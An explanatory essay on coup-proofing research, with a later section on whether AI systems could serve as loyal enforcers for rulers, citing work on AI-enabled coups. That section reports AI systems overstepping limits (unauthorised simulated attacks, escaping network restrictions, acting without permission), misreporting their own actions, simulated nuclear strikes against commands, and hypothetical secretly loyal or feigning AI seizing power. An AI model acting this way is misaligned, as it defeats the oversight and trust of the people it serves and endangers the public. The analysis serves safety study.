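Most early writers assumed that rulers coup-proof more as the danger of a coup grows. Sudduth argues the opposite, first in the study of purges she published under the name Koga. Because a purge can provoke officers to strike at once, an army that could easily overthrow a ruler can deter him from weakening it.

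A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose that a purge makes the officers attempt a coup at once, and that a ruler who survives it is safe for good. If he leaves the officers alone, he has a 40 percent chance of eventually falling to them. During a crisis, when an immediate coup would have a 60 percent chance of success, he does better to wait. A few months later, when he is stronger and the chance has dropped to 10 percent, he does better to purge. The purge helps him because his advantage is temporary. A ruler whose officers will always be weak has little to gain from purging them.

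Testing this was difficult because purges and the risk of a coup affect each other. Koga first estimated each dictator's yearly chance of losing power to a coup, then tested whether that chance predicted purges. To separate cause from effect, she needed factors that affect the risk of a coup but don't directly affect the ruler's wish to purge. She used the previous year's military budget as a share of the economy, a measure of ethnic divisions, and whether the country was Bolivia, where coups replaced dictators most often.

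A dictator with the average yearly risk of being overthrown, 4 percent, had a predicted chance of purging the military of about 5 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the chance was about 4 percent. This contradicts the older view that dictators purge more when they are in more danger, but the difference is small. Most of the difference was in purges of the most senior officers. Purges of ordinary soldiers did not depend on the risk, which makes sense because ordinary soldiers can't organize a coup.

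The statistical method may not fully separate cause from effect. That would happen if a ruler sets the military budget partly according to how much he fears his officers, or if ethnic divisions affect both whom he purges and how dangerous the army is.

Purges are also only one kind of coup-proofing, so Sudduth ran another test using the size of paramilitary forces relative to the army in 201 countries between 1968 and 2003. Belkin and Schofer had given each sign of coup risk the same weight, but her model estimated the weights from actual coup attempts and allowed for error in the result. Her article *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* (2017) reports strong support for the claim that coup-proofing declines as coup risk rises.

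The older view may still be right about differences between countries. A long history of coups gives every ruler of a country a reason to want protection that rulers elsewhere lack, but he may wait years until he can safely get it. If so, comparisons between countries tend to make coup-proofing look less effective than it is, because the countries that do most of it are more prone to coups. Comparisons of one country over time tend to overstate its effect, because rulers choose calm years to do it.

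### What rulers do after a failed coup

A failed coup can create the kind of moment that Sudduth describes. In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue that a ruler learns from it which officers and ministers oppose him. He can then remove them, along with others he suspects, before they organize again. Insiders who stayed loyal are less likely to object, because they have just seen that a rival faction could have taken their places.

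After taking over Libya in 1969, Muammar Gaddafi shared power with eleven other officers on a Revolutionary Command Council. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. In 1975 several council members and army officers attempted a coup against him. Gaddafi cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later, and began putting men from his own tribe into sensitive army posts. After an air force unit rebelled in 1980, he built up paramilitary forces, including a brigade under one of his sons.

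To find out whether this was typical, Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They used a score from 0 to 1 for how far a ruler personally controls the regime. Four of its eight indicators are forms of coup-proofing: personal control of the security services, a paramilitary force loyal to the ruler, promotion for loyalty, and purges of officers from other groups. The score rose by an average of 0.06 in years when a dictator survived a coup attempt and by 0.009 in other years. The rise was about 0.07 in comparisons that covered the three years before and after a failed coup and allowed for differences between rulers. Over longer periods it was smaller and the statistical evidence was weaker.

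Timoneda and colleagues tested whether rulers grab power whenever something frightens them by looking at failed assassinations and the start of civil wars. They found no rise in rulers' power like the one after failed coups. This supports the idea that what a failed coup reveals about insiders matters more than fear alone. The comparison can't fully rule out that some rulers had already begun to gather power and provoked the coup by doing so.

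Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued in 2016 that rulers who survive a failed coup may instead liberalize, to remove the grievances behind it. Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power also makes it easier for rivals to organize, so a frightened ruler has more reason to concentrate it.

In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Artem Kyzym uses difference-in-differences to test the effect of failed coups on counterbalancing alone. This method compares the change in regimes that had a failed coup with the change over the same period in regimes that didn't. To use invented numbers, if the first group went from an average of 2.0 counterweights to 2.8 and the second from 1.5 to 1.9, the estimated effect would be 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 of a counterweight. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without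 the failed coups. That assumption fails if rulers were already dividing their armies and this provoked the attempts.

Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing after failed coups, with Sierra Leone and Turkey as examples. In Sierra Leone, Siaka Stevens survived a coup attempt in March 1971, brought in soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to protect him, and executed the army commander, John Bangura. He then built up his paramilitary police. After Turkey's failed coup in July 2016, President Erdoğan's government put the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, fully under the interior ministry and dismissed thousands of officers. It also disbanded the presidential guard regiment because some of its members had joined the coup. A government can therefore remove one counterweight while strengthening another, so a simple count of forces may not show the change.

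Stevens was one of De Bruin's two successful cases, but by the time his police became strong, he had already purged some of the officers most likely to resist. The purge may have protected him afterward as much as the police did.

Failed coups could also distort the wider statistics. Koga found that dictators who had recently survived a coup attempt were more likely to face another failed one, although their overall chance of facing an attempt didn't change significantly. She attributes this to a few determined opponents who keep trying but can't find enough allies. If a ruler survives a coup, creates a guard, and defeats another small group of plotters the next year, the guard will seem to have helped, although the plotters might have failed anyway. A study has to compare rulers with similar recent histories to avoid this mistake.

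### Sixteen signs of coup-proofing

Researchers also have to decide what counts as coup-proofing, and common measures can give very different pictures of the same country. If one country has an army of 80,000 and 20,000 paramilitaries, and another has the reverse, both have an effective number of 1.47 forces, but paramilitaries make up 20 percent of the combined force in the first and 80 percent in the second. On De Bruin's measure, neither has a counterweight if the paramilitaries answer to army headquarters.

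Researchers disagree even more sharply about military spending. Powell counts generous funding for the army as coup-proofing because it makes officers more content. Jin counts spending cuts, because a poorer army is less able to seize power. Doubling the defence budget therefore counts as more coup-proofing by Powell's measure and less by Jin's.

Jin's solution is to treat coup-proofing as something that researchers can't observe directly but can estimate from many signs, as an examiner estimates a student's ability from many questions. He used 16 yes-or-no indicators for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Eight concern security forces, such as a presidential guard or a unit near the capital outside the army's command. Six record whether civilians hold various cabinet posts, and the other two are military purges and cuts in military spending. The chance that a country shows a given indicator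 is

Pr(yes) = exp[a(Θ + b)] / (1 + exp[a(Θ + b)])

Here Θ (theta) is the country's level of coup-proofing in that year. The value b is higher for indicators that are common even in weakly protected regimes, and the value a measures how sharply an indicator separates weakly protected regimes from strongly protected ones. If b is −1, for example, a country with Θ = 1 has a 50 percent chance of showing the indicator. With that b and a = 1, a country with Θ = 0 has a 27 percent chance and one with Θ = 2 has a 73 percent chance. With a = 3, the chances are 5 and 95 percent, so the indicator is much better evidence of the country's level of coup-proofing. The model estimates a, b and Θ together from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the weights.

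In Jin's results, militarised police appeared even in weakly protected regimes. Forces outside the army's command and counterweights near the capital appeared mainly in strongly protected regimes, so they distinguished the two kinds well. Monarchies had the highest average level of coup-proofing, followed by party dictatorships, personal dictatorships and military regimes. In Pakistan, the level was much higher under civilian leaders such as Benazir Bhutto than under the generals Zia-ul-Haq and Musharraf.

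Some of this follows from the choice of indicators. A general who gives ministries to fellow officers scores low by definition, even if he watches his army closely. Jin left out the appointment of relatives to powerful posts because he thought it measured a ruler's control over the whole elite. The indicators also don't cover ethnic stacking in the officer corps, informers, or limits on training, although Saddam Hussein relied on all three. Removing the three civilian posts least connected with security changed the weights of the remaining indicators, so the weights depend partly on Jin's choices.

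Higher scores on Jin's scale went with fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups. Each additional point, on a scale from about −1.8 to 1.9, went with about 35 percent lower odds of an attempt, or about 44 percent lower within the same country over time. One possible explanation for the larger reduction within countries is that countries more prone to coups do more coup-proofing, but their rulers choose safer years to do it.

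When Jin controlled for democracy and income per person, only the effect on attempts remained statistically significant. De Bruin, by contrast, found that counterweights lowered the success rate of coups but not the number of attempts. The two studies partly measure different things. Jin's figures for success cover every country in every year, including years with no attempt, so they measure how often coups overthrow rulers, whereas De Bruin measures how often attempts fail. Jin's scale also includes civilian ministers and purges, which may discourage plots in ways that a new guard doesn't.

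These results also can't independently prove that coup-proofing works. Jin treats the link between his scale and fewer coups as evidence that the scale is valid, but this reasoning already assumes that coup-proofing prevents coups.

Even the number of coups differs from one list to another. Albrecht and colleagues compare their own list with several others, including one by Monty and Donna Marshall of the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group. These four lists all cover 1950 to 2017.

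| List | Attempts | Successful coups | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| De Bruin | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The first two totals look almost the same, but Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They also required plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven. A result that depends on a few dozen coups could therefore change with the list. Timoneda and colleagues ran their tests on two lists to guard against this, and found an immediate rise in personal control with both.

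### Does coup-proofing only buy time?

Holger Albrecht is more sceptical about what coup-proofing achieves. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing* (2015), he used data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. He found that coups became rarer but rulers stayed in office longer, so a ruler's risk of being ousted by a coup at some point in his tenure did not change, even in coup-proofed regimes.

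Both findings can be true at once. A ruler with a 5 percent yearly risk of being overthrown has about a 26 percent chance of falling within six years, and one with a 1.5 percent yearly risk has about the same chance over twenty years. Coups would be far rarer in the second case, but a similar share of rulers would eventually fall to one. Albrecht accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time and stops runs of coups like Syria's in 1949, but he denies that it removes officers' general willingness to attempt a coup.

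A defender of coup-proofing could accept nearly all of this. Fourteen extra years in office matter a great deal to a ruler, and Belkin and Schofer also thought that Asad was containing a coup risk that remained high. Albrecht and Eibl later found that certain measures reduced certain kinds of coup, depending on the officers' rank. On this reading, the "myth" is the belief that a ruler can end the danger permanently.

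Albrecht also found that attempts cluster soon after a change of ruler and again when a ruler has been in power so long that his authority is fading. Omar al-Bashir's fall in Sudan in 2019, after almost thirty years, fits the later cluster, although it happened after Albrecht's data end. The earlier cluster is harder to reconcile with Sudduth, who argues that a ruler who has just taken power in a coup is briefly safer because his rivals can't organize. But her argument is about successful coups, so new rulers may face many attempts and defeat most of them. Albrecht also covers only one region and includes every kind of change of ruler, not just coups.

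Gassebner and colleagues ran millions of statistical models, and the results left Gutmann, one of the researchers, unconvinced that counterbalancing prevents coups. This is a serious objection to the claim that guards deter plotters, because a strong effect should have appeared in many of the models.

But running more versions can't remove a bias they all share. If threatened rulers create more guards, the comparison is misleading in every version that doesn't measure the threat. Some controls can also hide a real effect. Earlier coups strongly predict later ones, for example, but if a guard prevented a coup five years ago, controlling for past coups removes part of the guard's benefit from the estimate. And Gutmann treats the effect on whether attempts succeed as an open question, though De Bruin's evidence is strongest on that effect.

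Accounts of individual coups avoid part of the problem. Diem's guard gave loyal troops time to rescue him in 1960, whatever his reasons for recruiting it. But historians know much less about plots that officers abandoned because of a guard, since officers who change their minds rarely leave a record. Case histories can therefore seldom show that a counterweight deterred a coup.

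## Could AI systems serve as perfectly loyal enforcers?

Rulers coup-proof because they depend on armed people, who can plot against them, refuse orders, ask for more money or fight badly. The research organisation Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, but if AI systems and robots could do all of those jobs, a leader could replace the people with systems that obey him above the law and the institutions they are supposed to serve. The paper calls this singular loyalty, meaning only that a system follows the instructions of one person or a small group.

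The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than any that existed when it was made. The AI would have to outperform top human experts at tasks such as planning operations and designing weapons, and control robots good enough to replace soldiers. According to the argument, loyalty to one person would not come about by default, since there would be pressure for machines that follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the machines obey him. Engineers may struggle to specify when a machine should refuse an order, and generals may not trust it to decide. In one scenario, a government facing a rival power rushes to deploy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

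A ruler wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could stop other units from intervening. The force that protected him from his officers could also help him dissolve the legislature. That would be a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne leave out of their list of coups.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss that could happen without anyone planning it. It argues that a government's need for human soldiers and police restrains it in two ways. The government can't harm them, or the people they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Governments will still want to automate these forces, to keep up with rival states, to save money, and because AI systems under firm control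 don't build power bases of their own. Each step may look sensible even as it weakens the restraint.

### Plots with fewer people in them

A colonel planning a coup has to find out which captains would follow him, and a robot platoon would have no one for him to approach. But people would still write and update its software and issue its orders, and they could conspire instead.

The engineers who maintain AI enforcers would be far fewer than the officers they replaced, which helps both the ruler and plotters. If one recruit in twenty would inform, a plot that needs three engineers has about an 86 percent chance of staying secret, four times the chance of one that needs thirty officers. The ruler could watch three engineers more closely than thirty officers, so the real chance would be lower. But each engineer could also contribute much more to a coup. A captain who joins brings his company,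 if it follows him, whereas a change to software that every unit shares would reach the whole force.

Forethought calls a system secretly loyal if it appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, and thinks leaders of AI companies are most likely to arrange this. It describes the deception that developers could train into 2025 systems as basic and easy to discover. Hidden loyalties could become much harder to find as AI systems take over the work of building other AI systems, though detection methods should also improve. An outsider with far better hacking tools than anyone else might also seize or disable many machines at once, particularly if the machines shared the same weaknesses.

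Machines that share software can also fail together by accident. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters that lost navigation and some communications in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line. Soldiers in a garrison can panic or fall asleep, but they don't share a software fault that could disable them all at once.

### South Korea, December 2024

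On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. The opposition-controlled National Assembly could lift it by a majority vote, and soldiers and police went to the parliament building. Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the army's Special Warfare Command, later testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote. Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his superior gave him a similar order, and that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to parliament. Another officer said he himself had delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what they were for.

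At about one in the morning, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it some three and a half hours later. He denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. The Constitutional Court didn't believe him and dismissed him from office in April 2025. It said the assembly had managed to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their jobs half-heartedly.

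Yoon was stopped largely because troops were slow to carry out his orders. Few officers openly defied him, and Kwak had already sent in troops, some of whom broke windows to get into the building. Machines loyal only to the ruler would neither refuse nor stall. This is the clearest case of AI removing a human check, though that check was never dependable. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers killed large numbers of civilians in Gwangju.

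It is harder to say what machines bound to the law would have done. The president had the legal power to declare martial law, and the court did not rule on how he had used it until four months later. Forethought itself asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when the authorities disagree about what is legal. It adds that a leader with good AI advisers could prepare justifications designed to get past a machine's objections. Colonel Cho saw that dragging lawmakers out of parliament was wrong before the court ruled, but soldiers in other countries have obeyed worse orders.

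### Would a machine change sides?

Soldiers can also abandon a ruler by standing aside. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. A robot army might survive one too, but robots have no careers to protect, and obedient ones would have kept fighting for Asad in 2024.

Plotters would also lose the help of undecided units, because machines under orders don't wait to see who is winning. So obedient machines could protect a ruler better in the first hours of a coup than most human guards have.

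Machines loyal to a ruler may be just as loyal to whoever captures him. A robot guard that obeys whoever holds the president's authority has none of a human guard's reasons to resist the men who have seized him. If Mali's President Keïta had commanded robots in 2020, the soldiers who made him read out his resignation could also have made him read out orders to the robots. Capturing the ruler already helps plotters greatly, and it might help them even more if the machines obeyed only him.

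Designers could program an AI guard to ignore orders that the ruler gives under duress. A person or another system would then have to judge when he is under duress, and whoever controls that judgement could cut him off from his guard. His death raises the same problem, because a guard loyal to one man needs a rule about who commands it after he dies, and the people who can change that rule gain power as he grows old.

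### Pay, skill and honest reports

The better placed human guards are to overthrow a ruler, the more they can charge for their loyalty, but machines need no pay. Heather Roff argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that this would make autonomous weapons attractive to dictators for use at home. She draws on work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which leaders stay in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support they need. A leader who could repress those people cheaply and reliably would have less need to reward them.

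Roff considers the objections that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return, and that populations eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. She accepts that both may hold in some countries. But she doubts that the past is a good guide, because every past system of repression relied on people, whom she calls corruptible and fickle. Her argument is about incentives, and she offers no data on what rulers have bought.

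The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Robots need parts, chips, power and updates, and a supplier the ruler can't quickly replace can demand more money, much as a guard commander can. Some of the money spent on soldiers' loyalty would go to suppliers instead.

AI could ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence. Competence doesn't make a reliably obedient machine more dangerous to the ruler, so he could let robot units train together, share information and act without asking the palace first, all of which Saddam Hussein restricted in his army. But developers often train AI systems on people's approval of their answers, which can teach the systems to flatter. A dictator who punished unwelcome reports might end up with a machine that told him what he wanted to hear.

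### The new guards

The problems of conspiracy and price therefore both lead back to the people who build, update and supply the machines. Much like a guard commander, they would be close to the ruler, hard to replace, and able to do him great harm. On this view, the guardianship dilemma would remain after automation, with these people as the guardians.

Most rulers could not build a robot force themselves and would have to buy it abroad. They would then depend on the supplier's government, much as some rulers have relied on Cuban or Russian protectors. That government might withhold an update or back a rival general who offered better terms. Like the alliances and weapons that Brown and colleagues studied, the robots would substitute for a strong army, but the supplier could switch them off.

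Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks authoritarian governments are as exposed as democracies. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that technology companies already supply governments with systems for core security and surveillance work. Veitch thinks governments that build autonomous AI into their basic functions downgrade themselves, because law and command no longer control what the systems do. His argument comes from legal theory, and he doesn't test it on a particular dictatorship. China looks like a difficult case for his argument because its government has strong control over its companies.

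Forethought answers the objection about new guards by arguing that if AI systems can also do the engineering, a leader could replace the engineers and eventually even the allies who helped him take power. The number of people he had to trust would then fall towards zero, which no form of coup-proofing has achieved.

But a dictator would still have to know that the systems were loyal to him. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this kind of checking with arms control. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody has a comparable test for AI systems, and attempts to read their internal workings have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. A dictator could ask one AI system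 to inspect another, but he would have to trust the inspector. Saddam's son never told him that his repaired vehicles would not start, and vehicles are much easier to check than AI systems.

### Do AI systems keep to their orders?

Much of the argument so far has assumed that AI systems would obey somebody, which developers can't yet guarantee. In late September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

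The UK government's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it sometimes continued after testers told it that anything not on a list was off limits. In some runs the model acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, but went ahead on the grounds that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

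On 20 September another OpenAI system, which was supposed to work offline during training, found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, by which time a coup could already be over.

None of these systems was a weapon or was taking a rival's side. They seem to have overstepped while pursuing the tasks people had set them. A ruler with a guard like this would have to worry less about betrayal than about excess. A unit told to clear a square, for example, might do far more than he intended and turn a protest into an uprising. Fujimoto and Benz describe a more direct warning from a military simulation with 12 language models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. However, a text simulation is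 very different from a real command post.

OpenAI's difficulty also looks a little like the loyalty-competence trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined than earlier models to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. When officers showed too much initiative, Saddam forbade it. A ruler could restrict his machines in the same way, with a similar loss of fighting power.

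This evidence counts against perfect obedience in 2026, but it can't show that later systems will have the same faults. OpenAI was also free not to release its model, whereas a ruler who feared a coup next month might use a flawed system anyway. Forethought raises the worse possibility that a system only pretends to be obedient, helps a leader take power, and then takes it from him.

### What rulers can buy now

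About 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, according to the political scientist Michael Horowitz in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Many are defensive guns that shoot down missiles arriving too fast for a person to react. Many drones can also engage targets automatically, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes. Armies have tried out newer AI-guided weapons in Ukraine, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes some of these trials as the weapons' first real use. Still, people control most drones remotely. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that competition may push armies to hand more decisions to machines, but he expects it to take decades for war to move faster than people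 can think.

Guarding a palace takes a much wider range of abilities than destroying an incoming missile. A guard has to tell loyal troops from mutineers in the same uniform, hold a building for hours, and decide whether a general at the gate has come to help.

Remote control could help a ruler well before robots can do all this. A reader who replied to Roff's article on Duck of Minerva pointed out that operators of riot-control robots could be fewer than riot police, out of physical danger, and gathered in a few places where a handful of armed loyalists could watch them with the help of digital records. Quinlivan's figures can be used to estimate the effect. If each operator could do the work of five guards, the trusted group that a Syrian ruler needed to keep order by force would shrink from about 17.5 percent of the population to about 3.5 percent. Each man in Saddam's tribe would have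 had to do the work of about 140. Rulers from small minorities would gain the most.

It is difficult to establish whether dictators buy such weapons because they fear their soldiers will defect. Roff gives reasons to expect it, but democracies are also trying to replace soldiers with machines, so an autocrat's purchases don't reveal his motive. The evidence on surveillance is firmer. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of unrest across China with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Local unrest led to more purchases, which then reduced later unrest. But the study concerns protesters, not the loyalty of the security forces. Police still have to arrest the protesters that cameras recognise, and the people who run the camera network become more important.

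### Rules, rival suppliers and outside checks

The safeguards that Forethought proposes for AI look a lot like coup-proofing, but they are meant to protect a constitution from a country's leaders as well as from plotters. The table lists the main safeguards with the closest precedent for each among human forces.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Nearest human precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Train systems to refuse unlawful orders | A leader using the force against the law | The commanders in Seoul |
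| Divide command among officers, or require several approvals | One person directing enough machines for a coup | Soviet commissars who had to countersign orders |
| Buy from several independent suppliers | One corrupted supplier controlling the whole force | Parallel militaries |
| Fit an off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI | A coup by the machines continuing once it has started | Saudi limits on air force fuel |
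| Let outside auditors inspect the system, its training data and its code | Hidden loyalties going unnoticed | Rival security services |

Using several suppliers can reduce the risk of a coup. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, and a coup needs two-thirds of the machines. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that a corrupt supplier has enough machines. With three independent suppliers of equal size, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent, because two would have to be corrupt. This assumes that those two would work together. If all three build on the same underlying AI, one corrupted model could be enough, and the chance is back near 5 percent. Forethought therefore wants the AI behind the weapons to come from several projects too.

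The history of human armies suggests a drawback to dividing an army among three AI systems. The chance that at least one of the three is corrupt rises to about 14 percent. One rogue third of the army could not win quickly, but it might be able to keep fighting, as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces have.

Binding machines to the law leaves open who interprets the law in a disputed case. Forethought considers training systems to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, but those writers could have intentions that nobody else knew about. A committee of interpreters might use its position to take power. If a system relied on the text alone, someone could exploit a loophole. Forethought recommends very extensive testing on strange cases, which is sensible but won't settle a real constitutional dispute. It also suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's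 own citizens, so that any uprising would be left to human soldiers. Soldiers could then still refuse to fire on citizens, the situation in which refusal has mattered most, though machines could still surround a parliament without firing.

Outside overseers need to understand what they are inspecting. Forethought wants legislatures, courts, independent auditors and company employees to see what the most powerful AI systems can do and how their owners use them, because a project far ahead of all others could be the only one able to check its own work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also proposes the broader step of spreading data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping access to advanced AI open to many parties.

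A leader bent on seizing power could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that he couldn't change a supplier's contract terms alone, and that leaders who never find an easy opportunity to seize power may never try. That is plausible where courts and rival parties can object, and Forethought says its analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies. A dictator would have strong reason to want several suppliers, frequent audits and an off-switch, provided that the auditors report to him and he controls the switch, but much less reason to want machines that refuse unlawful orders.
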